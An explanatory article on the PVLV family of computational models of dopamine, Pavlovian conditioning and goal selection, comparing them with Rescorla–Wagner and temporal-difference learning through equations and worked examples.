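# PVLV and biologically based models of Pavlovian learning, motivation and goal selection

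## Pavlovian conditioning, dopamine and reward prediction error

PVLV (short for "primary value, learned value" and pronounced "Pavlov") is a family of computer models of the brain circuits that control dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in many forms of learning. The models deal primarily with Pavlovian conditioning, in which, for example, a dog learns that a bell signals food. Randall O'Reilly, Michael Frank, Thomas Hazy and Brandon Watz published the first version in 2007. O'Reilly's group later moved from modeling the value of cues to modeling how an animal chooses a goal, sticks to it and sometimes gives it up. The current form of that theory is called Rubicon.

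All of this work is based on single-neuron recordings that Wolfram Schultz's laboratory made in monkeys, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, and on two learning rules used to interpret the recordings mathematically.

### Pavlovian and instrumental learning

Suppose a monkey hears a tone and gets a drop of juice two seconds later. The juice is an unconditioned stimulus (US) because it matters to a thirsty animal without any training. The tone means nothing to the monkey at first, but after enough pairings the monkey starts to lick when it hears the tone. The tone is now a conditioned stimulus (CS), and the early licking is a conditioned response. This learning is Pavlovian because the juice comes whatever the monkey does. If the monkey had to press a lever to get the juice, the learning would be instrumental.

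The two kinds of learning are hard to separate in practice. O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues (2007) note in *PVLV* that the two interact, and that researchers think the same dopamine signal at the time of reward trains both.

Simple pairing does not explain what the animal learns. If the tone and juice come at unrelated times, the monkey does not learn to respond to the tone. Even perfect pairing can fail to produce learning. In blocking, which Leon Kamin described in the late 1960s, a rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light and gives food after both. Although food always follows the sound, the rat treats the sound as if it predicted nothing. The usual explanation is that the light already fully predicted the food, so there was no surprise to learn from.

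### What Schultz recorded

*Predictive Reward Signal of Dopamine Neurons* (Schultz, 1998) describes how Schultz's laboratory placed movable microelectrodes next to single dopamine cells in the midbrain of monkeys. The laboratory recorded each cell for 20 to 60 minutes while the monkey learned or performed a task, and recorded about 100 to 250 cells for each kind of task. Dopamine cells are easy to identify because their impulses are unusually long and come at a low rate. Researchers are mainly interested in brief bursts and dips in this slow firing, which they call phasic dopamine.

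*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) made famous an experiment in which a monkey got juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the dopamine cells fire a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, the burst comes at the cue instead, and the expected juice produces no change in firing. When the monkey makes a mistake and gets no juice, firing falls far below the background rate exactly when the juice would have come. In the published recording, that moment is more than a second after the cue and nothing happens in between, so some part of the brain must be keeping time.

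According to Schultz's review, about 75% of dopamine cells responded when a monkey's hand touched a hidden morsel of food, and 55 to 70% responded to cues that predicted reward. The responses began 50 to 110 milliseconds after the event and lasted less than 200 milliseconds. An air puff to the hand or a drop of salty water activated only 14% of the cells. During learning, the burst shifts gradually from the juice to the tone, and for a while both trigger it. When one cue reliably predicts another, the cells respond to the earliest cue.

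Dopamine neurons respond to when a reward arrives as well as to the reward itself. When Hollerman and Schultz delayed an expected drop of juice by half a second or a full second, firing dipped at the usual time and burst at the new one. When they gave the juice early, firing burst on delivery and did not dip at the usual time.

Schultz concluded from these findings that the dopamine response equals the reward that occurred minus the reward predicted, a difference called the reward prediction error. The error is positive when the outcome is better than expected, zero when it is as expected and negative when it is worse. Even in Schultz's own account, this formula does not cover everything the cells do. Loud clicks, or large pictures held right in front of the animal, still produced measurable activity after more than a thousand unrewarded presentations. Cues that only look like a rewarded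 cue also cause a weaker burst, often immediately followed by a dip.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner had put the idea of learning from surprise into an equation in 1972, well before anyone had made these recordings. Each cue *i* has a strength wᵢ, which starts at zero, and an input xᵢ, which is 1 if the cue is present and 0 if it is absent. The animal's prediction r̂ is the sum of the strengths of the cues that are present:

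r̂ = Σ wᵢxᵢ

When the outcome r arrives, the prediction error is

δ = r − r̂

and each cue that was present changes its strength by a fixed fraction of the error, where ε is the learning rate:

Δwᵢ = ε δ xᵢ

In this example, the learning rate is 0.5 and one drop of juice counts as a reward of 1. The monkey gets juice after the tone on three trials, and the experimenter withholds it on the fourth.

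| Trial | Juice (r) | Prediction (r̂) | Error (δ) | Strength of tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

If δ stands for the dopamine response at the time of the juice, the column of errors looks much like Schultz's data. The burst shrinks as the monkey learns to expect the juice, and omitting the juice produces a dip.

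The rule also predicts blocking. Once the tone has a strength of 1, adding a light gives a prediction of 1 + 0, which matches the juice, so the error is zero and the light gains no strength. The rule makes a stranger prediction about two cues that an animal has learned separately, each with a strength of 1. Together they predict 2 drops but only 1 arrives, so the error is −1 and, with the learning rate above, both strengths fall to 0.5. The animal should therefore respond less to each cue after more rewarded trials, and Rescorla found in 1970 that animals do. *Learning to predict*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, compares this to a barista with two regulars who each tip a dollar when they come in alone. When they arrive together one day and leave a dollar between them, she lowers her expectations of both.

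The rule cannot explain the burst Schultz recorded at the tone. When the tone sounds there is no juice yet, so r is 0, and δ can be positive only if the prediction is below zero, which nothing in this experiment would cause. If the model applied the tone's strength of 0.875 at onset, the error would be 0 − 0.875, a dip instead of a burst, and repeated dips would erase what the monkey had learned. If the model kept a separate prediction for each moment of the trial, it would learn that no juice ever comes at tone onset, and the error there would stay at zero.

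The missing burst matters because it can itself reinforce learning. O'Reilly and colleagues give the example of seeing cookies in a jar, which can trigger dopamine that reinforces walking over and opening the lid before any cookie is tasted. Animals also show second-order conditioning. If a light comes before a tone that they already associate with food, they start responding to the light, although food has never directly followed it. The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot produce this.

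### Temporal-difference learning

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced temporal-difference (TD) methods to psychology and biology in the early 1980s. The main change is in what the animal predicts. In place of the reward on this occasion, it predicts the sum of all the reward still to come:

V(t) = E[r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …]

Here E means the average over what might happen, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An animal that had to wait for the whole sum before checking its prediction would need to remember a great deal. TD learning avoids the wait because predictions at neighbouring moments have to agree with each other. What the animal expects now should equal the reward that comes next plus the discounted value of the moment after. Any mismatch is an error that it can use at once:

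δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

The animal then adds a fraction of δ to V(now). *Learning to predict* points out that setting γ to zero removes the future term and leaves the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

A small example shows how the burst moves from the juice to the tone. The trial has three moments, the tone, a midpoint and the juice, and both γ and the learning rate are 1 to keep the arithmetic easy. The monkey's predictions just after the tone, V(tone), and at the midpoint, V(mid), start at zero and can change. The prediction just before the tone is always zero because the tone comes without warning.

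| Trial | Error at tone | Error at midpoint | Error at juice | What the monkey learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = +1 | V(mid) rises to 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | V(tone) rises to 1 |
| 3 | 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | nothing more |
| 4 (no juice) | 1 − 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 − 1 = −1 | V(mid) falls to 0 |

On trial 1, only the juice is surprising. On trial 2, the surprise comes at the midpoint, because reaching it now predicts juice. By trial 3, the surprise has moved to the tone, where it stays because no earlier cue predicts the tone. Withholding the juice on trial 4 produces the dip in dopamine firing. One equation therefore explains all three of Schultz's findings. It also explains second-order conditioning, in which a light that precedes the tone produces its own prediction error because it leads to a moment whose value is already 1.

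With a realistic learning rate, the same process takes many more trials. Schultz, Dayan and Montague simulated trials with cues at time steps 10 and 20 and a reward at step 60. Over training, the model's response moved from step 60 to step 10. Omitting the reward on one trial partway through training produced a large drop in the response at step 60.

To get this result, they had to assume that the brain represents a cue as a row of separate signals, one for each moment since the cue appeared, each with its own adjustable weight. They admitted that almost nothing was known about how real neurons might do this. The table also includes a testable prediction, that a burst passes through the middle of the interval during training. O'Reilly and colleagues say there is no strong evidence of this burst, which is one of their reasons for building PVLV.

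The same error signal can also train actions, so the rule applies to instrumental learning too. An animal that repeats what it was doing when dopamine rose and avoids what it was doing when dopamine fell will tend to find reward.

### The brain areas involved

TD learning is an abstract algorithm that does not correspond to any single part of the brain. PVLV starts from the anatomy, and every version includes the same few structures.

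Dopamine neurons lie mostly in two neighbouring midbrain nuclei, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra pars compacta (SNc). Their fibres run to the striatum and the frontal cortex, among other places. Most researchers think the learning that shapes their firing happens in the areas that send them input.

One of those areas is the amygdala, a cluster of nuclei in the temporal lobe, just in front of the hippocampus. Its neurons respond both to rewards and to the sights and sounds that predict them, and it sends a large, probably excitatory projection to the dopamine cells. In PVLV, the amygdala learns the tone's value and drives the dopamine burst when the tone sounds.

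The ventral striatum is the lower part of the striatum, the input structure of the basal ganglia, and includes the nucleus accumbens. It sends inhibitory fibres directly to the dopamine cells. In PVLV, it learns when to expect a reward such as juice and cancels the dopamine burst that the reward would otherwise cause. Anatomists divide the striatum into patches, whose cells inhibit dopamine neurons directly, and a much larger surrounding matrix, whose cells can activate dopamine neurons indirectly by inhibiting other cells that inhibit them.

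The lateral habenula is a small nucleus whose activity makes dopamine neurons pause. In later versions of the PVLV model, the ventral striatum acts through it to produce the dip in dopamine firing when expected juice fails to arrive.

The remaining two areas are in the frontal cortex and matter more for goals than for simple conditioning. The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) represents the specific outcome the animal expects or is pursuing, such as juice rather than food. Animals with OFC damage have trouble adjusting when an outcome suddenly changes. The anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) is closely connected to the areas that plan movement, and in the models it represents how much effort a plan will take and how uncertain the plan is.

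### From PVLV to Rubicon

The 2007 paper presented PVLV as an alternative to TD learning. It kept the Rescorla–Wagner rule for the juice and added a separate learning system for the tone, so the model doesn't need a chain of predictions to link the two. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly revised the model in *Neural mechanisms of acquired phasic dopamine responses in learning* (2010), which reviewed the biology at greater length and added a component for novelty responses like those Schultz had recorded to unfamiliar sights and sounds.

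In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014), O'Reilly and his co-workers introduced goals through a general framework. They also built a working model that, in their view, demonstrated the basic sufficiency of the framework's principles. Mollick, Hazy and colleagues then gave the fullest account of dopamine in *A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (2020). Their model covers punishment as well as reward, and includes several subdivisions of the amygdala and an explicit lateral habenula. Throughout, it uses opponent pathways, which are paired groups of neurons that collect evidence for and against the same outcome.

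Rubicon takes its name from the river that Caesar crossed when he committed to civil war. Heinz Heckhausen and Peter Gollwitzer proposed the original psychological theory in 1987 to describe how people change once they commit to a goal. O'Reilly's group developed its own version independently in papers from 2014 and 2020, according to *Rubicon*, part of its online textbook, Computational Cognitive Neuroscience.

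The group builds its simulations on its own software. O'Reilly introduced Leabra in 1996 as a framework for simulating networks of brain-like neurons that learn both from errors and by association. Its successor, Axon, follows the same principles, but its neurons send discrete spikes instead of a continuous firing rate. Rubicon runs in Axon. According to the project's notes on pkg.go.dev, an index of software written in the Go language, Axon was first implemented in mid-2021, and the initial work on its frontal cortex, basal ganglia and reward-learning parts dates to December 2022.

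## How the primary value and learned value systems work

PVLV keeps the Rescorla–Wagner rule for the juice. That rule alone cannot produce the dopamine burst at the tone, so PVLV adds a second copy of it that can learn only at certain moments. The two copies run in parallel, and at any moment one of them sets the dopamine signal.

### The four parts

Each system has an excitatory part that raises dopamine firing and an inhibitory part that lowers it. O'Reilly and colleagues label these parts e and i.

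| Part | What it represents | When it learns | Proposed location |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVe | The reward the animal is getting now | Never | Lateral hypothalamus |
| PVi | The reward the animal expects now | At every moment | Patch cells of the ventral striatum |
| LVe | What a cue is worth | Only when reward is present or expected | Central nucleus of the amygdala |
| LVi | The same as LVe, learned much more slowly | Only when reward is present or expected | Patch cells of the ventral striatum |

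*Neural mechanisms of acquired phasic dopamine responses in learning*, by Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly, reviews the recordings behind these assignments. The lateral hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, has neurons that respond to food and water. They keep firing for food no matter how well an animal has learned to expect it, as PVe should. Some neurons in the central nucleus of the amygdala respond only to reward at first, then begin responding to a cue paired with it, as LVe should. In the ventral striatum, Schultz's laboratory found that 10 to 15% of the cells it recorded fired increasingly before an expected event. For 43 of 60 such cells, that event was the reward.

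The evidence is weakest on the type of cell in the ventral striatum. Nobody had shown that the cells with this build-up were patch cells, and Hazy and his co-authors called their case "compelling, but still somewhat circumstantial".

### Learning to expect the juice

The primary value error is the reward the monkey gets minus the reward it expects at that moment:

δPV = PVe − PVi

This is the Rescorla–Wagner error, with PVe in place of the reward r and PVi in place of the prediction r̂. The error adjusts the weights of PVi's inputs by the same rule as before.

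The inputs include signals of how much time has passed since the tone began. If juice always comes two seconds after the tone, PVi links the two-second signal to juice just as it would link a light to juice. In the 2007 simulations, each stimulus sets off a row of units that become active one after another, one per time step. PVi can therefore become active only when the juice is due. It then inhibits the dopamine cells, and their burst in response to the juice shrinks.

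PVi learns at every moment, including when the tone starts and no juice comes, so it stays quiet then.

### Learning what the tone is worth

LVe has to learn about the tone without learning that the tone itself brings no juice. O'Reilly and colleagues solve this with a filter, a switch that the primary value system controls:

PVfilter = 1 if PVe > θ or PVi > θ, and 0 otherwise

Here θ is a threshold. The filter is on when the monkey is getting juice or strongly expects it at that moment, and off the rest of the time. LVe learns only when the filter is on:

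Δwᵢ = ε (PVe − LVe) xᵢ if PVfilter = 1, and 0 otherwise

When the juice arrives, LVe moves the value it gives the tone towards the value of the juice. If the monkey expects juice and none comes, the filter is still on because PVi is high, and LVe moves the tone's value towards zero. When the tone starts, the filter is off, so LVe does not change. On the next trial, LVe responds as soon as the tone sounds, without needing a timing signal, because the tone is the input it has learned about.

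If the tone lasts ten time steps before the juice comes and LVe has a learning rate of 0.3, the filter lets the tone's value climb to 1 over training. Without the filter, the tone would lose 30% of its current value at each of the ten steps and regain some when the juice came, so its value would never rise above about 0.31, however long the training went on.

LVi follows the same learning rule at a much lower rate, and it inhibits the dopamine cells. The learned value error is the difference between the two:

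δLV = LVe − LVi

### Combining the two errors

Dopamine neurons send one broad signal, so the model has to choose between the two errors. The same filter decides:

δ = δPV if PVfilter = 1, and δLV otherwise

When juice is present or expected, the primary value system determines the dopamine signal, which reflects whether the juice was better or worse than expected. At all other times, the learned value system determines the signal, which then reflects the value of the current cue. O'Reilly and colleagues considered adding the two systems' errors together, but this would count the juice twice because both systems respond to it.

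The appendix to their paper gives the rule used in the simulations, in which the LV error always contributes to dopamine and the filter only switches the PV error on and off. They found that this version worked slightly better. The simulations use a scale on which 0.5 is neutral, 1 means reward and 0 means negative feedback or punishment. The filter turns on when PVe or PVi is above 0.8 or below 0.2, so the model can learn from negative feedback and punishment as well as reward. The example below uses the simpler scale from the previous section, where no juice is 0 and a drop of juice is 1.

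### A worked example

On each of five trials, a monkey hears a tone and then gets one drop of juice. The learning rate is 0.2 for PVi and 0.3 for LVe. LVi learns so slowly that it can be ignored here. The dopamine response is then LVe at the tone and 1 − PVi at the juice.

| Trial | Dopamine at tone | Dopamine at juice | Total | LVe afterwards | PVi afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
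| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 1.15 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 1.17 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.41 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

If the experimenter withholds the juice on a sixth trial, the tone still produces a burst of 0.83, and firing dips by 0.67 when the juice was due.

The burst at the tone grows while the burst at the juice shrinks, but each follows its own learning curve, so their sum is not constant. It rises from 1 to 1.17 and then slowly returns to 1 as both systems finish learning. In the TD example in the previous section, by contrast, the errors on every rewarded trial add up to exactly 1 because TD learning moves a single error from one moment to another.

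Recordings suggest that the two bursts are separate. According to Hazy and his co-authors, dopamine cells often fire at close to their maximum rate at both the cue and the reward for hundreds of trials. The learning rates in the table are too similar to reproduce that, so PVi would have to learn far more slowly than LVe. At a rate of 0.001, for instance, the burst at the juice would still be about 90% of its original size after 100 trials.

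Mollick and colleagues cite an even clearer case, in which the reward comes more than about four seconds after the cue. Dopamine cells then learn to respond to the cue but lose very little of their response to the reward, even after extensive training. In the 2007 model, this would happen if the timing signal were too imprecise for PVi to learn when the juice is due. LVe would learn as usual, and the total would climb towards 2.

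### Why dopamine does not train LVe

O'Reilly and colleagues ruled out using the dopamine burst at the tone to train LVe, although most theories treat dopamine as the brain's teaching signal. The burst would strengthen the same connection that caused it. If the tone has a value of 0.3 and each burst adds 30% of its own size, the value rises to 0.39, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.86 over the next four presentations, even if the monkey never gets juice again. It stops rising only when the connection reaches its maximum strength.

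After that, nothing could extinguish the response. A tone that predicts one drop of juice would also end up with the same value as a tone that predicts ten. O'Reilly and colleagues saw this problem in a 1999 model by Brown, Bullock and Grossberg. That model also has one pathway for the burst at the cue and another for canceling the burst at the reward, but it lets dopamine train both.

The LVe learning rule avoids the loop because it contains only the reward and LVe's own prediction, not dopamine. Learning stops when the two match, so LVe's prediction for a tone worth half a drop stays at half a drop.

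The burst at the tone can still train other parts of the brain. Hazy and his co-authors give the example of a rat that rears on its hind legs when it sees a new light. The rat soon gets used to the light and stops rearing, but the rearing comes back if food follows the light often enough. Rats with damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala still rear at a new light and still get used to it, but pairing the light with food doesn't bring the rearing back. Damage done after the rat has relearned to rear does not stop the rearing. PVLV accounts for these results. LVe drives a burst when the light comes on, and the burst strengthens what the rat is doing at the time, which is rearing. Once the striatum has learned the response, the rat no longer needs the burst.

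### What the slow LVi adds

In the simulations, the learning rate is 0.05 for LVe and 0.001 for LVi. At that rate, LVi needs about 700 rewarded trials to learn half the value of a tone, so it has almost no effect on a short experiment.

LVi's slower learning matters more when the reward changes. Suppose that after long training LVe is 1 and LVi is 0.6, so the tone produces a dopamine burst of 0.4. The experimenter then halves the juice. LVe soon falls to 0.5 while LVi hardly moves, so the tone now produces a dip of 0.1. The tone still predicts juice, but less of it than before, and the dip reflects that change.

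O'Reilly and Frank needed LVi for a model of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time. In that model, dopamine trains the basal ganglia to decide which information to hold. Without LVi, a familiar cue would cause a full dopamine burst every time and keep reinforcing the same action long after the model had learned it.

Real dopamine cells do respond less to a cue after long training. In monkeys, the burst falls to 50–75% of its peak and then persists over tens of thousands of trials. The 2007 equations do not predict this plateau. LVe and LVi learn towards the same value, so they should eventually cancel out for a tone that is always followed by juice. At a learning rate of 0.001, less than 1% of the burst would remain after 5,000 trials.

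Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly later suggested that the inhibition might come from an earlier cue or the setting of the experiment. A familiar room predicts the tone only loosely, so it would cancel only part of the burst. An earlier cue that reliably predicts the tone would cancel all of it, which is what recordings show. They proposed the outer part of the central nucleus of the amygdala as another possible location for LVi.

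### Keeping the burst at the start of the tone

The tone may last for several seconds, and LVe could drive dopamine throughout. Real dopamine cells fire only a short burst when the tone begins. The 2007 model limits the burst with synaptic depression, the tendency of a connection to weaken temporarily while it is in use. Each connection has a learned strength w and an effective strength w*, which changes at every step:

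Δwᵢ* = R (wᵢ − wᵢ*) − D xᵢwᵢ

R sets how fast the connection recovers, and D sets how fast it weakens. Both are 1 in the simulations, so the connection has its full strength on the first step of the tone and none while the tone continues. It recovers fully one step after the tone stops.

Only connections in use weaken, so if a light comes on while the tone is still sounding, the light's connection is still at full strength and can trigger its own burst. A simpler mechanism, in which LVe as a whole became less responsive, would also suppress the burst to the light.

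Synaptic depression worked poorly when the model had to tell several possible cues apart, and it did not match the amygdala, where cells in the central nucleus keep firing for as long as the cue lasts. In the 2010 version, LVe stays active throughout the tone, and dopamine responds to the change in LVe's activity since the previous step. If LVe goes from 0 to 0.8 when the tone begins and stays there, it adds 0.8 to the dopamine signal on the first step and 0 on each later step. Hazy and his co-authors suspected that this calculation happens in the dopamine nuclei themselves or in the pedunculopontine nucleus, a brainstem area that passes signals to them.

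A signal based on change also responds when LVe's activity falls. Taken literally, the 2010 equation would produce a dip in dopamine when the tone ends, if there is no juice at that moment and nothing keeps LVe active. Mollick and colleagues removed this effect in the 2020 model by letting only increases in amygdala activity reach the dopamine cells.

### Extinction and the threshold

When the juice stops coming, the animal has to unlearn both PVi's prediction of the juice and LVe's value for the tone. LVe can learn from the missing juice only while the filter is on, and without juice the filter is on only while PVi is above the threshold. LVe therefore has to finish unlearning before PVi falls below the threshold.

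Suppose PVi and LVe both start at 1 and the threshold is 0.2. With the learning rates from the worked example, PVi falls below the threshold after eight trials without juice. By then, LVe has fallen to 0.06, and the tone hardly produces a burst. If the two rates are swapped, PVi falls below the threshold after only five trials, when LVe is still at 0.33. The filter then turns off, and the tone keeps producing a burst of 0.33 on every later trial without juice. O'Reilly and colleagues therefore made LVe learn slightly faster than PVi. The long period in which dopamine cells respond to both cue and reward also suggests that LVe learns faster.

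The threshold also affects cues that predict juice only some of the time. Suppose the tone brings juice on half the trials. On the scale used in the simulations, PVi should settle at about 0.75, halfway between 0.5 for no news and 1 for juice. That is below the upper threshold of 0.8, so the filter turns on when juice comes but stays off when it doesn't. LVe would then learn only from the trials with juice, and the tone would end up with almost the same value as one that always brings juice. But recordings show that the burst at a cue reflects the average reward that follows it. The problem goes away if the model treats a missing reward as negative feedback with a value of 0, since that feedback is enough to turn the filter on.

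In the 2020 model, extinction no longer depends on this race between LVe and PVi, because separate amygdala cells learn that the reward has stopped coming.

### Trace and delay conditioning

In delay conditioning, the tone stays on until the juice arrives, whereas in trace conditioning a silent gap separates the tone from the juice.

LVe learns when the juice arrives, and each weight changes in proportion to its input at that moment. If the tone is still sounding, its input is 1 and its value rises. If the tone has stopped and nothing in the brain still represents it, its input is 0 and its value doesn't change, however much juice the monkey gets. So when there is a gap between the tone and the juice, the monkey can learn that the tone predicts juice only if some part of its brain keeps representing the tone until the juice arrives.

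O'Reilly and colleagues cite evidence that trace conditioning depends on the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, and on the prefrontal cortex, while delay conditioning depends on neither. The usual explanation is that these areas hold a memory of the cue until the outcome arrives, as PVLV requires. However, both studies cited as evidence used eyeblink conditioning, in which an animal learns to blink before something touches or irritates its eye. They support the need for a memory of the cue, but they did not test whether dopamine cells learn to respond to the cue.

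PVLV cannot learn a trace task on its own. In the 2007 simulations, the researchers kept the cue active themselves whenever a task needed it. Their larger model of the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia learns which cues to keep active and for how long.

Some TD models use an eligibility trace, a record of recent cues that fades over time, to connect a cue with a later reward. With a long enough eligibility trace, TD can learn delay and trace tasks similarly, so it is not obvious why only trace tasks should need the hippocampus or prefrontal cortex. TD supporters could reply that these areas hold the eligibility trace. O'Reilly and colleagues proposed a test of this reply. Without the eligibility trace, TD should learn poorly when the time between cue and reward varies, so animals with damage to these areas should learn poorly in delay conditioning with variable timing. If they learn as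 well as healthy animals, these areas do not hold the eligibility trace that TD needs.

### The novelty signal

The novelty component that Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly added in 2010 is called novelty value (NV). It starts at 1 for a new stimulus and falls a little each time the animal encounters it:

Δwᵢ = −ε NV xᵢ

With a learning rate of 0.1, for example, a picture has a novelty value of 0.9 after one viewing and about 0.35 after ten. When no reward is present or expected, the change in NV adds to the change in the learned value:

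δ = [δLV(t) − δLV(t−1)] + [NV(t) − NV(t−1)]

Here t is the current step and t−1 is the previous step. At the time of the reward, the PV error still replaces the LV error.

The novelty signal helps with trace conditioning, in which the brain has to hold the tone in working memory before it has learned that the tone matters. A burst for anything new encourages the basal ganglia to store it. If juice comes a few seconds later, the tone is still active and LVe can learn about it. As the tone becomes familiar, NV fades and LVe takes over the burst. If no juice ever comes, the burst fades. In the abstract of the 2010 paper, Hazy and his co-authors describe this as a "novelty bonus" that speeds up learning in trace conditioning and other tasks that depend on working memory.

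They suggested that the signal for visual stimuli comes from the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that responds to sudden visual events. It connects directly to the dopamine cells, and its effect on them weakens as a stimulus is repeated. Because NV falls to zero, it does not explain why loud clicks and large pictures never stopped activating dopamine cells in Schultz's recordings.

### How dopamine came to train the amygdala

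Keeping dopamine out of LVe's learning rule prevents the feedback loop, but it does not fit the biology well. Dopamine cells send many fibres to the amygdala, especially to the central nucleus, and blocking dopamine there impairs learning.

Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly considered three ways the brain might avoid the loop. The reward might train the amygdala directly, as in the 2007 equations. Inhibitory cells within the amygdala might stop it from learning when the cue appears. Or the dopamine from the cue might arrive too early to have any effect, because a connection has to be active for some minimum time before dopamine can strengthen it. They thought timing was the most likely answer. They also suggested injecting dopamine-blocking drugs into the central nucleus, which should prevent the burst at the cue from developing if dopamine does train the amygdala.

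Mollick and colleagues built the timing explanation into the 2020 model. They based it on an old finding that conditioning usually fails unless the cue starts at least 50 to 100 milliseconds before the reward. The 2020 model divides time into steps of 100 milliseconds, and its amygdala neurons use this learning rule:

Δw = ε x(t−1) (1 + |δ|) (y* − y(t−1))

The term x(t−1) is the cue's input on the previous step, and y(t−1) is the amygdala neuron's activity on that step. The term y* is the neuron's current activity, which both the reward and dopamine can change. Learning also speeds up with the size of the dopamine signal, |δ|, whether the signal is a burst or a dip.

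In a typical trial, a tone starts and juice arrives two steps later. The tone's onset causes a burst of dopamine, but there was no tone on the step before, so x(t−1) is 0 and the burst can no longer strengthen the connection that caused it. When the juice arrives, the tone has been on for two steps and x(t−1) is 1, so the juice and its dopamine can strengthen the tone's connection. Learning therefore depends on bursts from events after the cue's onset, which also gives the model a way to explain second-order conditioning within the amygdala. The 2007 version could not explain this.

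The printed equation does not quite match its description. Mollick and colleagues write that learning needs at least some phasic dopamine, because otherwise the amygdala would unlearn the tone's value when the juice ends. But when δ is 0, the factor 1 + |δ| is 1, so learning continues without phasic dopamine.

Some evidence for the timing rule comes from the striatum, where researchers who controlled dopamine cells with light found that dopamine could change connections only if it came between about 50 milliseconds and 2 seconds after the receiving neuron was active. Mollick and colleagues call this a proof of concept, since nobody had shown the same effect in the amygdala.

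The timing would also have to be quite precise. Schultz measured a response delay of up to about 100 milliseconds, so if juice follows the start of a tone by 100 milliseconds, the tone's burst begins up to about 100 milliseconds after the tone starts, and the juice's burst up to about 200 milliseconds after. The amygdala would have to learn from only the second burst. But a burst can last almost 200 milliseconds, so the end of the tone's burst may overlap with the start of the juice's. The 2020 model avoids this problem because it treats each 100-millisecond step as a single moment. Mollick and colleagues planned to build a version that runs more continuously, in which the tone's burst could no longer fit into one step.

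## PVLV compared with temporal-difference learning

PVLV and TD learning predict much the same dopamine responses once training is over, but they differ in how those responses develop. When a tone is repeatedly followed by juice, TD learning produces a single prediction error that starts at the juice and moves back to the tone, so the burst gained at the tone is the one lost at the juice. In PVLV, the amygdala learns to drive the burst at the tone while the ventral striatum learns to cancel the burst at the juice, and either change can happen without the other.

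Adding up the errors over a whole trial tests this difference. With γ = 1, the TD error at each moment is r + V(next) − V(now). In the sum, each V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the predictions before the tone and after the juice are zero, so only the reward is left. A drop of juice worth 1 therefore produces errors that add up to 1 at every stage of learning, and a lower γ makes the total smaller. PVLV has no such limit, and full bursts at both the tone and the juice would add up to 2.

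### Bursts at both the tone and the juice

Ljungberg, Apicella and Schultz found in 1992 that dopamine cells burst strongly at both the cue and the reward early in training. Mollick and colleagues list this among their main reasons for separating the two systems. O'Reilly and colleagues cite a similar 2005 result from Pan, Schmidt, Wickens and Hyland.

In TD(0), the simplest form of TD learning, each error changes only the value of the moment just before it. If the wait is long, the burst at the juice has nearly disappeared by the time one appears at the tone. TD(λ) avoids this by giving each moment in the trial an eligibility trace, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by γλ at every later step. An error changes the value of each earlier moment in proportion to its trace, so a surprise at the juice can change the value of the tone directly.

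The table compares the two versions on the three-moment trial used earlier (tone, midpoint, juice), with a learning rate of 0.5 and γ = 1.

| Trial | TD(0): tone | TD(0): midpoint | TD(0): juice | TD(0.9): tone | TD(0.9): midpoint | TD(0.9): juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

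With λ at 0.9, the tone and the juice both cause bursts on trial 2, and the burst in the middle is a tenth of its former size. Pan and his co-authors used a high λ to reproduce their own recordings. With λ at 1, the middle burst vanishes, and the tone's value changes by ε(1 − V(tone)) on each rewarded trial, which is the rule PVLV uses for LVe. The two theories can therefore behave almost identically at the tone, so finding bursts at both the tone and the juice on the same trial does not favor either theory.

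The sizes of the bursts are more informative, because each version's errors still add up to 1 on every trial. If cells fire at close to their maximum rate at both events for hundreds of trials, as Hazy and his co-authors reported, the total is too high for TD. A TD supporter could answer that firing near the maximum rate is a poor measure of error size.

### Long delays

In 2008, Fiorillo, Newsome and Schultz, and separately Kobayashi and Schultz, varied the time between cue and reward. Beyond a few seconds, the longer the delay, the less training reduced the dopamine burst at the reward. At the longest delays, the response to a predicted reward was statistically indistinguishable from the response to a random one, although the animals knew the task thoroughly. The dopamine cells still learned to burst at the cue. That burst shrank with longer delays, but more gradually than the reduction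 at the reward did.

TD supporters usually explain the surviving burst by uncertainty about time. An animal that cannot judge eight seconds precisely is still partly surprised when the juice comes. But timing uncertainty can explain only part of a full burst. If the juice is certain to come, its value cannot fall during the wait, because it is getting nearer. An unexpected drop causes a burst of 1, so the burst at the expected juice should be no bigger than 1 minus the burst at the tone. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, for example, juice eight seconds away is worth 0.43 when the tone sounds, so the burst at the juice should be at most 0.57, even in an animal with no sense of time.

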